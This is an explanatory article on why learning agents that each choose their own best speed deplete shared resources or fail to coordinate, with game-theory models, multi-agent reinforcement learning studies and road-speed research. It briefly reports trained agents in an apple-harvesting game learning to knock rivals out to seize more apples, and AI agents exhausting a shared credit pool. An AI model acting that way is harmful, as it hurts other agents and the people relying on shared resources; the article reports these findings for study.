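# When learning agents each choose their own best speed: tragedies of the commons and coordination failures

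## What a speed choice is, and how its costs fall on others

A speed choice is any decision about how fast to act, such as how fast to drive, how quickly to harvest a fish stock, how much data to send each second, or how soon to release a product. Computer programs now make many of these choices, and some learned to make them by trying actions and repeating the ones that were rewarded. When several agents share a road, a fish stock or a market, the speed that is best for each one can leave the group worse off than if everyone had gone slower. Economists have studied this problem since at least the 1950s, mostly under the name "tragedy of the commons", and artificial intelligence researchers took it up in the 1990s.

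Suppose four farms pump water from one well, which rain refills slowly. When all the pumps are on their slow setting, the farms together take as much water as the rain puts back, and each farm earns 10 a day. Any farm can switch to a fast setting and draw a little more than its share of the refill. The extra water earns that farm another 3 a day, but the water level drops, and every farm, including the fast one, pays 2 a day more to lift its water. A farm that speeds up therefore gains 1, while its three neighbours lose 2 each. This holds however many neighbours are already pumping fast, so all four speed up. Each then gains 3 and loses 8, so it earns 5 a day instead of 10. If they carry on, the well eventually runs dry.

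In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, the farms are players and what each one earns is its payoff. When all four farms pump fast, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. A farm that slowed down alone would save 2 a day in pumping costs but lose 3 in sales, so its payoff would fall from 5 to 4. The social optimum, the set of choices with the highest total payoff, is for all four to pump slowly, which earns them 40 a day in total instead of 20. The gap comes from external cost, the part of the cost of a player's action that falls on others. Each fast pump costs the four farms a total of 8 a day, of which its owner pays only 2.

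A choice is "rational" here if it is best for the player given what the others do, even if it is not wise. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) point out in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* that even an especially clever user who saw the trap could not change the outcome by being the only one to hold back.

### Four ways to impose a cost by going fast

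The well is a case of depletion, in which fast use runs down a stock. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues describe a digital version in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report for the Australian government. An organisation gives a team of AI agents a fixed daily pool of credits for a paid online service. Each agent calls the service whenever a call would help with its own task. The pool runs out well before the reset, and every task stalls, including those of agents that used the service sparingly. In fisheries and pastures, overuse also reduces regrowth, because the amount that grows back depends on the amount still there. Selfish actions also tend to bring immediate benefits, while their harm to the group builds up over a longer period. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) includes this delay in its definition of a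 social dilemma played out over time.

Crowding is different because it doesn't use anything up. When everyone in a household streams video over one internet connection, each stream slows the others, and the connection recovers as soon as they stop. The harm to others is delay, which depends heavily on how busy the connection already is, so adding one stream to an idle connection delays nobody.

A fast agent can also take a prize or a place from a slower rival. Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, lists first come, first served, with long queues, as one way to ration entry to crowded national parks. Under that rule, a visitor who arrives an hour earlier gets in instead of somebody else. If everyone responds by setting out an hour earlier, the same number of visitors get in and all of them have lost an hour's sleep. Races to buy concert tickets, or to be first with a new product,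 work the same way. The group loses the effort people spend on hurrying, or the care they skip to save time.

The last kind of cost comes from moving at a speed that others do not expect. On a road where traffic flows at 70 miles an hour, a car doing 50 forces others to brake and change lanes, and so does a car doing 90. The economist Charles Lave studied the American 55-mile-an-hour limit in 1985 and found that the fatality rate was strongly linked to the spread of speeds but had no statistically discernible link to average speed. "Variance kills, not speed," he wrote, as quoted by SENSE, a website critical of photo radar. That is too strong as a general rule. *Misapplications Reviews*, a column written during the same debate, noted that road deaths in the United States dropped substantially after the limit came in, and argued from common sense and physics that slower driving explained at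 least part of the drop. The National Academies' *Managing Speed* treats average speed and the dispersion of speeds as separate statistics, which seems sensible. A driver who matches the traffic removes one source of danger, but that doesn't settle how fast the traffic as a whole should go.

Expectations matter for learned behaviour too. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained one language model on American driving conventions and another on Indian ones. American drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, while Indian drivers pull over to the left. When the two models shared a simulated road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the specialised training. The failures came from mixing the conventions, since each works well among drivers who share it.

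Depletion, crowding and the race for a prize can each produce a tragedy of the commons, in which every user gains from taking more whatever the others do. Unexpected speed produces a coordination problem, in which the best speed for one driver is close to everyone else's. The risk is that agents end up at clashing speeds, or all settle on a poor one that nobody can gain by leaving on their own. The exact test for telling the two problems apart is whether an agent would still gain by speeding up if all the others held back. Real situations often mix the types. For example, a driver who weaves through heavy traffic crowds the road, takes gaps that slower drivers were about to use, and surprises everyone nearby.

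These costs depend on the setting, not on speed alone. Hardin observed that dumping waste does the public no harm on an empty frontier but becomes unbearable in a city. Similarly, a fast pump harms no one else if nobody else uses the well.

### Gordon's fishery and Hardin's pasture

The modern theory of the commons began in the summer of 1951, when Howard Scott Gordon, a young Canadian economist, surveyed the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island for a federal fisheries board. *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs his findings from his papers and early publications. Lobster landings had not risen in years, although the number of traps and fishermen had grown substantially, and the fishermen earned little. Gordon spent the next three years developing that observation into a general argument.

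*The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (Gordon, 1954) traced most of what people called depletion or overexploitation to the fact that the sea yields no economic rent, meaning no surplus over the cost of fishing. The surplus disappears because newcomers decide whether to fish by looking at the average catch per boat, not at how much they would add to the total. Suppose ten boats land 10 tonnes a week each, and an eleventh would bring the average down to 9.5. The fleet's total would rise only from 100 tonnes to 104.5, so 5 of the newcomer's 9.5 tonnes would be fish that the other boats would have caught. If a boat costs the equivalent of 9 tonnes a week to run, the newcomer still joins, and others follow until the average catch barely covers the cost of a boat. Gordon counted fishing effort in general, so the argument applies to speed as well as the number of boats, because a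 boat that fishes twice as fast has the same effect on the stock as two boats.

Gordon also showed that the most profitable level of fishing effort is lower than the level that catches the most fish. A fleet can therefore fish too much, in the economic sense, while its total catch is still rising. Gordon attributed this excess effort to the fishing grounds belonging to everyone who wanted to use them, and he named common pasture and petroleum as similar cases.

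Hardin, an ecologist, reached a far larger audience fourteen years later with the example of a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds one more animal keeps all the proceeds of its sale, a gain of nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the overgrazing, so his own part of the loss is only a fraction of −1. He therefore keeps adding animals, and so does everyone else. Hardin applied the same reasoning to pollution, where people put something into the commons instead of taking something out. A factory's share of the harm from its waste is smaller than the cost of cleaning the waste up.

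Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) note that Hardin credited the idea to lectures William Forster Lloyd gave in the 1830s, but did not mention Gordon or Anthony Scott, the two economists who usually get the credit for the modern theory. The omission affects how people understand the problem. Karpoff (2021) calls Hardin's essay influential but conceptually flawed, because it derives the tragedy from free will in a finite world and so leans towards coercion as the cure, whereas Gordon and the economists who followed him looked at property rights. Hardin's herdsmen also rush towards ruin, while Gordon's fishery can stabilise and go on producing fish indefinitely, though its fishermen only cover their costs. Harm from speed therefore ranges from a wasted surplus to collapse, and Elinor Ostrom later documented many real communities that have governed their commons well enough to avoid both.

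### From herdsmen to trained policies

Computer scientists encountered this problem when they began building systems of many programs that shared resources. Turner (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons and Distributed AI Systems*, argued that agents using a resource near its capacity would overuse it, as Hardin said people do. Turner considered conventions, private ownership and Hardin's "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon" as remedies.

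In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number, its reward, as it acts, and an algorithm adjusts its policy so that it collects more reward in future. The policy is the rule by which the agent turns what it observes into actions, and is now usually a neural network. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) asked which rewards a designer should give a group of such learners, assuming each will succeed in earning high reward, so that the group as a whole also does well and avoids a tragedy of the commons. They saw that the designer has an advantage over a legislator, who has to work with the interests people already have, because the designer can choose the agents' interests from the start.

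In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) modelled cooperation over time, where older models had treated it as a single choice to cooperate or defect. They argued that cooperativeness is a property of whole policies and comes in degrees. This suits speed choices, because no single step towards the next fish or apple is greedy, but the rate over many steps can be. Perolat and colleagues then built a game in which agents collect apples that grow back faster when more apples are left nearby. Each agent does best by harvesting as fast as possible, but the group does best when its members hold back.

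Both teams used independent learners, which each improve their own reward and treat the other agents as part of the environment. An independent learner does not model what the others are learning or how they will respond to it. Leibo and colleagues describe this as a kind of bounded rationality and adopted it partly to keep training tractable.

The games are mixed-motive, which *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) defines as having rewards that are "neither fully aligned nor strictly opposed". The four farms, for example, all want water in the well, but each wants more of it for itself. According to *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), the standard test environments for multi-agent learning have mostly covered pure teamwork or pure competition. They have covered the mixed case less systematically, although it includes supply chains, joint ventures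 and much other economic life.

A trained policy need not reason about any of this to behave like Hardin's herdsman. The algorithm makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever brought it reward, without accounting for other agents' losses. In the apple game, the agents began by moving at random and learned to head for dense patches of apples. After about 900 episodes of training, they were harvesting so fast that the stock collapsed in each episode. The stock recovered later in training, but not because the agents had become concerned for the group. They had learned to get more apples for themselves by briefly knocking rivals out of the game, which left fewer agents harvesting at once. Hardin allowed for unreflective behaviour in people too, writing that they make such calculations "more or less consciously".

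The same caution applies to agents built on large language models, even though they produce text that looks like deliberation. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), by Reid and colleagues, uses words like "planning" and "competing" to describe patterns in an agent's outputs, without implying human-like understanding or intent. Such an agent may drain a shared pool simply because its instructions described a task and didn't mention the pool. The paper adds that the tasks people assign to different agents can compete unintentionally, and that the agents may then settle into behaviour that is stable for each of them but poor for the system.

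## The arithmetic of a shared channel

The four farms had only two pump settings, but most agents can choose from a range of speeds. A small model from computer networking lets us calculate how far above the best speed they will go and how the loss grows with the number of agents. Tardos and Vazirani (2011) present it as a problem of sharing bandwidth in *Basic Solution Concepts and Computational Issues*, the opening chapter of the textbook *Algorithmic Game Theory*.

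In the model, n agents send data through one channel with a capacity of 1. Each agent i picks a sending rate xᵢ between 0 and 1, and X stands for all the rates added together. The agent's payoff is

xᵢ(1 − X),

which is its rate multiplied by the fraction of the channel that is still free. The free fraction works as a measure of connection quality. An agent sending at 0.2 earns 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 if it has the channel to itself, but only 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 if the others send 0.5 between them. *Nash Equilibria and Pareto Efficient Outcomes*, a chapter of lecture notes on game theory, applies the same formula to the fraction of a lake that each person fishes.

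### The rate each agent picks

Suppose the other agents send at a combined rate of t. An agent that sends at rate x then gets a payoff of x(1 − t − x). Raising x sends more data but worsens the connection, and the two effects balance where the slope of the payoff, 1 − t − 2x, is zero. The agent's best rate is therefore (1 − t)/2, half the capacity the others leave. Alone on the channel, it would send at 1/2. If the others send at 0.6, it would send at 0.2.

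In a Nash equilibrium, each agent takes half of the room that the others leave. The other half stays free, so the free part of the channel is as large as each agent's rate. The n rates are therefore equal, and together with the free part they divide the channel into n + 1 equal pieces. Each agent sends at 1/(n + 1) and earns 1/(n + 1)², so together they earn n/(n + 1)².

The group's total payoff is X(1 − X), however the agents divide X. It peaks at 1/4 when X = 1/2, so the group does best when it leaves half the channel empty. If the agents share that half equally, each sends at 1/(2n). Dividing the best total by the equilibrium total gives the loss ratio, (n + 1)²/(4n).

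| Number of agents | Rate each one picks | Share of the channel in use | Total payoff (best possible: 0.25) | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 67% | 0.222 | 1.125 |
| 10 | 1/11 | 91% | 0.083 | 3.025 |
| 100 | 1/101 | 99% | 0.0098 | about 25.5 |

Two agents lose little, but a hundred agents earn about a twenty-fifth of what they could. No single agent looks greedy, since each uses less than 1% of the channel and at most twice its equal share of the optimum. But together they nearly fill the channel, so each unit of data earns 0.01 instead of 0.5.

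### The cost that no agent counts

When agent i raises its rate slightly, the connection gets worse by the same amount for everyone. If the other agents' rates sum to t, their combined payoff falls by t per unit of extra rate. Agent i's own payoff changes by 1 − X − xᵢ per unit, where 1 − X is what an extra unit earns and xᵢ is the damage to the data the agent was already sending. The agent's calculation includes this damage to itself but not the loss to the others.

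If the agent did subtract t, it would stop speeding up when 1 − X − xᵢ − t reached zero. Since xᵢ + t = X, this happens when 1 − 2X = 0, at the optimal total of 1/2. Omitting t therefore accounts for the whole gap between the equilibrium and the optimum, and a charge of t per unit of rate would close it.

Suppose ten agents start at the optimum, each sending at 0.05 and earning 0.025. If one of them switches to its own best rate, 0.275, its payoff triples to about 0.076. The other nine agents' payoffs fall to about 0.014 each. Together they lose 0.101, twice what the fast agent gained. In this model, this two-to-one ratio holds for any number of agents who start from equal shares of the optimum.

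As on Hardin's pasture, an agent in a larger group bears a smaller share of the harm it causes. If all agents are equal, one that speeds up bears half of the resulting damage in a group of two and 1% in a group of a hundred.

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, also measured the conflict by asking what fraction of the group's total payoff must be added to each agent's own payoff before the agents settle on a social optimum. For this game no finite fraction is enough. The group's total is flat at its maximum, so a slight increase in one agent's speed barely lowers the total but clearly raises that agent's own payoff. Agents can still come close to the optimum. If ten agents gave the group's total the same weight as their own payoff, they would fill 65% of the channel instead of 91%, and would earn 92% of the best possible total instead of 33%.

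The "social" optimum covers only the agents in the model. The algebra is almost the same for firms that each decide how much of a product to make, because every extra unit lowers the price for all of them. They too produce more than would be best for them as a group. But as *Nash Equilibria and Pareto Efficient Outcomes* points out, this analysis leaves out the customers, who benefit from the lower price. Whether an equilibrium is too fast therefore also depends on how the speed affects people outside the model.

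### Two speeds and a prisoner's dilemma

With two agents, the optimal rate is 1/4 each and the equilibrium rate is 1/3 each. If agents can choose only slow (1/4) or fast (1/3), there are four possible outcomes. The table gives the payoff of the agent whose choice is on the left.

| | The other agent is slow | The other agent is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow (1/4)** | 1/8 = 18/144 | 5/48 = 15/144 |
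| **Fast (1/3)** | 5/36 = 20/144 | 1/9 = 16/144 |

For example, if a fast agent uses 1/3 of the channel and a slow one uses 1/4, together they use 7/12 and leave 5/12 free. The fast agent earns 1/3 × 5/12 = 5/36, and the slow agent earns 1/4 × 5/12 = 5/48.

If the other agent is slow, an agent gets 20/144 by going fast and 18/144 by staying slow. If the other is fast, it gets 16/144 by going fast and 15/144 by staying slow. Going fast is better either way, so both agents do it and get 16/144 each, although both would have got 18/144 if they had stayed slow. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Researchers call the two incentives to go fast greed and fear. Greed is the gain from exploiting an agent that stays slow, here 2/144, and fear is the loss an agent avoids by not being the only slow one, here 1/144. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) notes that a social dilemma needs at least one of these incentives,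 and that games like the prisoner's dilemma have both. This assumes the agents choose only once. Agents that meet repeatedly can reward each other for staying slow.

When agents can pick any rate, the best response to a faster rival is to slow down. If one agent sends at 1/4, the other does best at 3/8. The first then does best at 5/16, and as they keep responding, the rates approach 1/3 from both sides. Limiting the choice to two speeds hides this, because the fast speed of 1/3 beats the slow speed of 1/4 whenever the other agent sends at less than 5/12, which covers both speeds in the table. Against a rival sending faster than 5/12, the slow speed does better.

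### Reading a Schelling diagram

A payoff table becomes unwieldy with more than two agents because each agent adds a dimension. The Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, avoids this by plotting an agent's payoffs against the number of other agents that cooperate by going slowly. One line shows the agent's payoff from going slowly, and another shows its payoff from going fast. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) states the assumption behind the diagram, which is that an agent's payoff must depend only on its own choice and on how many others cooperate, not on which ones do.

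With ten agents on the channel, the slow speed is 1/20 and the fast speed is 1/11. The table gives four points from each line, in thousandths.

| Slow agents among the other nine | Payoff if slow | Payoff if fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 12.7 | 19.4 |
| 6 | 18.9 | 30.6 |
| 9 | 25.0 | 41.7 |

Both lines rise to the right because every agent benefits when others slow down. The fast line is higher everywhere, so each agent does better by going fast whatever the others do, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to go fast. This is a dilemma because each agent gets 8.3 when everyone is fast (the left end of the fast line) but would get 25.0 if everyone were slow (the right end of the slow line). If the lines crossed and the slow line were higher at the right end, everyone going slow would also be an equilibrium.

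The gap between the lines is ten times as wide on the right as on the left. An agent gains most from defecting when all the others are holding back, so full cooperation is the hardest to sustain.

*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* also defines a minimum viable coalition, the smallest number of cooperators who each do better than they would if nobody cooperated. On this channel, that number is two. One agent that slows down alone drops from 8.3 to 6.6, but two that slow down together get 8.6 each. The pair is still unstable because either agent could get 12.0 by speeding up again.

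For agents with learned policies, nobody can work out the lines from a formula, so researchers measure them. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) measured them for a five-player version of the apple game. To produce restrained agents, they changed the game so that some players could not pick apples where few were left. They trained these players alongside unrestricted ones and plotted the average payoff of each kind. The diagram confirmed that the game is a social dilemma. Such a diagram depends on which policies the researchers count as restrained, so it doesn't cover every way of playing the game.

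### The price of anarchy

Computer scientists usually express the loss from self-interest as the price of anarchy, a ratio that compares the worst Nash equilibrium with the social optimum. According to *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2007), Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou introduced the measure in 1999 under another name. If the ratio is defined so that larger values are worse, a value of 1 means that self-interest does no harm, so there is little to gain from controlling the agents.

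For the channel, the price of anarchy is the loss ratio (n + 1)²/(4n), as long as overfilling the channel gives its users negative payoffs. The textbook version sets those payoffs to zero instead, which allows further equilibria. Suppose ten agents each send at 1/9. Any nine of them fill the channel, so the tenth earns nothing at any speed and has no reason to slow down. Everyone earns zero, so the price of anarchy is infinite. The ratio (n + 1)²/(4n) is then only the price of stability, which compares the optimum with the best equilibrium. The zero-payoff equilibria are fragile, because an agent loses nothing by slowing down, and once one agent stops sending, each of the others can earn something by slowing down.

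In other settings the loss has a firm limit. In one example, drivers choose between a long road that always takes an hour and a short road whose travel time, in hours, equals the fraction of drivers on it. The short road never takes more than an hour, so everyone uses it and takes an hour. If half used the long road, the other half would arrive in 30 minutes, and the average would be 45 minutes. The price of anarchy is 60/45, or 4/3. The economist Arthur Pigou described an example of this kind in 1920.

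*Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007) shows that 4/3 is also the worst possible value for any road network in which the delay on each road is a constant plus a multiple of its traffic. This holds when each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. If there are fewer players who each control a sizeable and equal amount, the limit is 5/2. *How Bad is Selfish Driving?* (Zanardi, Sessa et al., 2022) adapts such bounds to cars that choose how to drive as well as where.

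The limit rises when delay grows more steeply with traffic. If each driver is a tiny share of the traffic, the price of anarchy can reach about 2.15 when delay can grow with the fourth power of traffic and about 3.5 with the tenth power, and it grows without bound as the power increases. As on the channel, this happens because each driver ignores the delay they add for others. On a road with traffic x and delay c(x), a driver experiences c(x) but also adds x·c′(x) to the others' total delay, where c′(x) is the rate at which delay rises with traffic. When delay is a constant plus a multiple of traffic, this added delay is never larger than the driver's own. When delay is proportional to the fourth power of traffic, it is four times as large.

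Steepness does not explain the loss on the channel. The crowding penalty per unit of data is X, which rises no more steeply than the delay on Pigou's short road, but the loss still grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. This happens because agents on the channel choose how much to send, whereas Roughgarden's drivers choose only a route and the amount of traffic is fixed. Each new agent therefore adds to the total, until crowding cancels nearly all the benefit of sending. Choosing a speed is often like choosing how much to send, because an agent that works faster usually uses more of the resource.

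Even then, the loss need not grow with the number of agents if they have a reasonable alternative. *Nash Equilibria and Pareto Efficient Outcomes* includes a game in which each player either uses a shared resource or stays out and earns a fixed 0.1. Each user earns 1.1 minus 0.1 for every player using the resource, including itself. In the worst equilibrium ten players use the resource, although total earnings would be highest with five. With ten players, the price of anarchy is 3.5. With a hundred, it is only 1.25, because ten still use the resource and the other ninety earn their 0.1 regardless.

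The opposite happens in *The Networked Common Goods Game* (2010), where each agent divides its effort between a private good and one that all n agents share. Effort spent on the shared good benefits everyone, but an agent counts only its own benefit. In the worst case all the effort goes into private goods, and the price of anarchy can grow almost in proportion to n.

The same distinction affects how much extra capacity helps. Roughgarden proves that when traffic is fixed and delay rises sharply as a link fills, doubling the capacity of every link reduces delay at least as much as routing all the traffic optimally over the original links. On the shared channel, agents respond to doubled capacity by doubling their rates. Their total payoff also doubles, but a hundred agents would need a channel about 25 times as large to earn what they could have earned on the original channel by all limiting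 their rates.

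## Telling a tragedy of the commons from a coordination failure

When a group of agents is going too fast, we can usually tell a tragedy of the commons from a coordination failure by asking whether an agent would go slowly if it were sure that all the others would. The group faces a tragedy of the commons if the agent would still speed up. If it would slow down, the group has a coordination problem, which becomes a coordination failure when all the agents go fast anyway. They are then stuck in a poor equilibrium, even though there is a better one that no agent would benefit from leaving.

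The four farms at the well face a tragedy of the commons. A farm whose neighbours all pump slowly still gains 1 a day by pumping fast, so it would pump fast even if it fully believed their promise to pump slowly. Slowing it down requires changing what it earns, whereas in a coordination failure a believable promise is enough.

### A stag hunt between two drivers

Suppose two cars share a narrow, winding road. If both go slowly, each driver has a safe and easy trip, worth 4. If both go fast, the trip is tense but neither car holds up the other, and each driver gets 2. If one goes fast and the other slowly, the fast driver saves time but has to brake and overtake, and gets 3. The slow driver is tailgated the whole way and gets 0. The table gives the payoff of the driver whose choice is on the left.

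| | The other driver is slow | The other driver is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | 4 | 0 |
| **Fast** | 3 | 2 |

A driver who is sure the other will go slowly does better by going slowly too, which gets 4, than by going fast, which gets 3, so this is a coordination problem. It has two equilibria in which neither driver chooses at random. In one both go slowly, and in the other both go fast. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone.

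Drivers are rarely sure what the other will do. If the other driver goes slowly with probability p, going slowly pays 4p on average and going fast pays 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Going slowly is therefore better only if p is above 2/3. A driver who thinks the other is 60% likely to go slowly should go fast, even though both would prefer that they both go slowly.

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten named the two ways of comparing such equilibria. Both drivers going slowly is payoff dominant, because it gives each of them a higher payoff than the other equilibrium. Both going fast is risk dominant, which in a symmetric game like this one means that fast is the better choice against an opponent who is equally likely to do either, with an expected payoff of 2.5 compared with 2 for slow. In 1988 Harsanyi and Selten proposed that rational players would choose the payoff-dominant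 equilibrium, but by 1995 Harsanyi had come to favour risk dominance.

There is a good argument for the later view. Imagine a large population of drivers who meet in random pairs and usually do whatever is best given how the others drive. If everyone is slow, just over a third have to switch before fast becomes the better choice for the rest, compared with two-thirds for a switch from fast to slow. Occasional mistakes are therefore more likely to tip the population from slow to fast than back. In models of this kind, as mistakes become very rare, the population spends almost all its time in the risk-dominant equilibrium. But the result depends on how people adjust. In some models where they copy whoever is doing well, the population ends up at the better equilibrium.

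In a larger group, each driver needs more confidence in every other driver to make going slowly worthwhile. Suppose ten drivers share the road, and one fast driver is enough to spoil the trip for all the slow ones. Going slowly is then worthwhile only if the chance that all nine others are slow is at least 2/3. If they choose independently, each needs about a 96% chance of being slow.

A third game, chicken, fits neither description. Two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. If both slow down, each gets 3. If only one slows down, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither does, they crash and get 0. A driver who is sure the other will slow down does best by going fast, as in a tragedy of the commons, but a driver who is sure the other will go fast does best by slowing down. In the stable outcomes, one driver goes fast and the other slows down, so the difficulty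 is deciding who slows down.

The same resource can produce more than one of these games. On the shared channel from the previous section, two agents choosing between rates of 1/4 and 1/3 face a prisoner's dilemma. If the fast rate is 0.45 instead, they play chicken. Two agents at that rate leave only a tenth of the channel free and earn 0.045 each, while an agent at 1/4 earns 0.075 against a fast one.

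### When the same agents meet again

All of this assumes that the agents choose only once. Suppose instead that the two agents on the channel choose between 1/4 and 1/3 in every round, with no fixed last round. Their payoffs per round, in units of 1/144, are again 18 each if both are slow and 16 each if both are fast. If one is fast and the other slow, the fast one gets 20 and the slow one gets 15.

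The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much an agent values later reward relative to present reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next round is worth 9 now, and the same payoff two rounds away is worth 8.1.

Suppose each agent goes slowly until the other goes fast, then goes fast forever. An agent that goes fast first gains 2 in that round, earning 20 instead of 18, but loses 2 in every later round, earning 16 instead of 18. With a discount factor of δ, the later losses total 2δ/(1 − δ), which is at least 2 when δ is 1/2 or more. The threat of going fast forever then keeps both agents slow. The threat is believable because going fast is the best reply to an agent that will always go fast.

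Mutual fast play remains an equilibrium however patient the agents are, because an agent whose partner always goes fast can only lose by slowing down. Repetition therefore turns a tragedy of the commons into a coordination problem rather than solving it. This is clearest if we treat the choice of rule as a single choice. With a discount factor of 0.9, the average payoffs per round are as follows.

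| | The other retaliates | The other is always fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Retaliate** | 18 | 15.9 |
| **Always fast** | 16.4 | 16 |

This is a stag hunt, but a much easier one than the drivers faced. Starting slowly lowers an agent's average payoff by only 0.1 a round if the other agent is always fast, and raises it by 1.6 if the other agent retaliates. An agent should therefore start slowly if it thinks there is at least a 6% chance that the other will do the same. Less patient agents need more confidence. With a discount factor of 0.6 they need a probability of at least 50%, and with a discount factor of 0.5 they need to be certain.

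If agents choose between the two speeds that the previous section used for larger groups, and one fast agent makes all the others go fast forever, the threshold for the discount factor is 1/2 for any number of agents. If a cheating agent can pick its best rate instead, the threshold is about 0.53 for two agents, 0.75 for ten and 0.96 for a hundred. In a large group, a cheating agent can multiply its payoff many times over for one round, so agents must care a lot about later rounds to resist cheating.

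The rule also needs conditions that many real settings lack. Agents have to see how fast the others went, and if one of them misreads a speed, it can start permanent retaliation by mistake. If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody has a reason to hold back in that round, so the threat no longer deters anyone in the round before it, and so on back to the first round.

### The argument over road speed

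Drivers' choice of speed is a good test of the distinction because researchers have argued for forty years about whether it is a tragedy of the commons or a coordination failure. Charles Lave made the case for coordination in *Speeding, coordination, and the 55 m.p.h. limit* (1985). He reasoned that average speed determines how bad a crash is, while the spread of speeds determines how often cars have to pass each other and so how often they collide. A speed limit could then help by holding speeds down or by getting drivers to travel at similar speeds.

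McCarthy's *Effect of Speed Limits on Speed Distributions and Highway Safety* reviews Lave's regressions and the dispute that followed. Lave ran twelve regressions with American states as the units, one for each of six types of road in each of two years, 1981 and 1982. Each related the fatality rate to average speed, the spread of speeds, the level of enforcement and access to medical care. Lave measured the spread as the gap between the average speed and the speed that 85% of drivers stay below. Average speed had no statistically significant effect in any of the twelve regressions, and in ten its estimated effect was slightly negative. Lave concluded that police should aim to reduce the spread, and that slow drivers are a hazard as well as fast ones.

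The evidence for the spread of speeds was weaker than the slogan suggests. McCarthy points out that the spread was insignificant in half of the regressions, including both for urban interstates. Those regressions explained at most 27% of the variation in fatality rates between states, and some explained almost none. Of all the regressions, only the two for rural interstates explained more than half of the variation. Lave may have left out other causes of road deaths, such as drinking and the age of drivers.

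Three comments appeared in 1989, and all found that average speed matters too. Levy and Asch, using data for 1985, found that speed and spread each make the other more dangerous. They estimated that the spread raised the fatality rate significantly only where traffic averaged about 64 miles an hour or more, well above their sample's average of 55. Fowles and Loeb found separate effects of speed and spread in data for 1979. Snyder (1989) measured the spread above and below the median speed separately. According to McCarthy, the gap between the median driver and faster ones raised deaths, while the gap between the median driver and slower ones had no effect.

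Snyder's result is the hardest to reconcile with Lave's. If mismatched speeds were the only danger, a car going 15 miles an hour slower than the rest should be about as dangerous as one going 15 faster. Earlier studies had found this symmetry, with crash rates lowest near the average speed and higher on both sides. But the Federal Highway Administration notes that many of the slow cars in those crashes were probably stopping, turning or entering the road, which would make slow driving look riskier than it is.

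Lave (1989) replied that the critics had mixed different types of road. Fowles and Loeb, for instance, had used interstate speeds to explain deaths on all of a state's roads. When Lave re-estimated their models with other groupings, the results were mostly consistent with the original results. McCarthy was not fully persuaded, because people who get used to driving fast on an interstate may also drive faster on other roads, in which case interstate speeds do belong in the calculation.

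Lave's own data had a similar weakness, because a state is a very large unit. *A Case Control Study of Speed and Crash Risk* (Davis, 2006) showed how grouping can hide an effect that is present in every case. Davis simulated pedestrians running in front of cars, using simple physics and traffic measurements from 25 residential streets. In each encounter, the car's speed helped determine whether it could stop in time. Yet when Davis compared whole streets, the estimated effect of average speed on the chance of a collision was only about a third of its standard error, which is indistinguishable from zero.

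Changes in the law give better evidence than comparisons between states, though not always a clearer answer. In 1987 the federal government let states raise the limit on rural interstates from 55 to 65 miles an hour. Ashenfelter and Greenstone, in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, estimated that the higher limit raised speeds by about 4% and fatality rates by roughly 35%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the general level of speed is harmless. But the spread of speeds may also have had an effect, because it seems to have grown too. In federal figures for 18 states that adopted the new limit, the spread increased by 0.7 miles an hour and average speed by 3.4. Lave had found weak signs that a higher limit might narrow the spread, but these figures suggest the opposite.

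*Did the 65 mph Speed Limit Save Lives?* (Lave and Elias, 1994) looked at all the roads in each state and found that the higher limit reduced statewide fatality rates by 3.4% to 5.1%. Lave and Elias argued that police moved from catching speeders on interstates to more useful work, and that drivers moved from country roads to the safer interstates. The two findings can both be true, but only barely. Rural interstates accounted for about 9% of road deaths, so a 35% rise there would add about 3% to a state's total. For the statewide rate to fall by 3.4%, deaths on all other roads would have to drop by roughly 7%. Lave and Elias had some evidence that traffic shifted, but their evidence that police changed their work came mainly from a few states and from police representatives.

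More recent work still gives Lave's idea some support. *Safety performance metrics for decision making*, which covers main roads in Georgia, reports that gaps between drivers' speeds were more informative about crashes than any single measure of speed. The measures it recommends include the gap between the median driver and the faster ones, which also mattered in Snyder's results.

Long stretches of German motorway have no speed limit. Maike Metz-Peeters compared 500-metre sections with and without one, using 2017 to 2019 data from about half the network. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Fewer Traffic Deaths with a Speed Limit of 75* (2025), a limit of 120 kilometres an hour reduced fatal crashes by 35%, crashes with severe injuries by 26% and crashes with minor injuries by 9%. The benefit seemed larger where traffic was light, though the differences between light and heavy traffic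 were only partly statistically significant. Metz-Peeters attributes the larger benefit to cars driving especially fast there, and at very different speeds. The study cannot separate the effect of lower speeds from that of more even ones.

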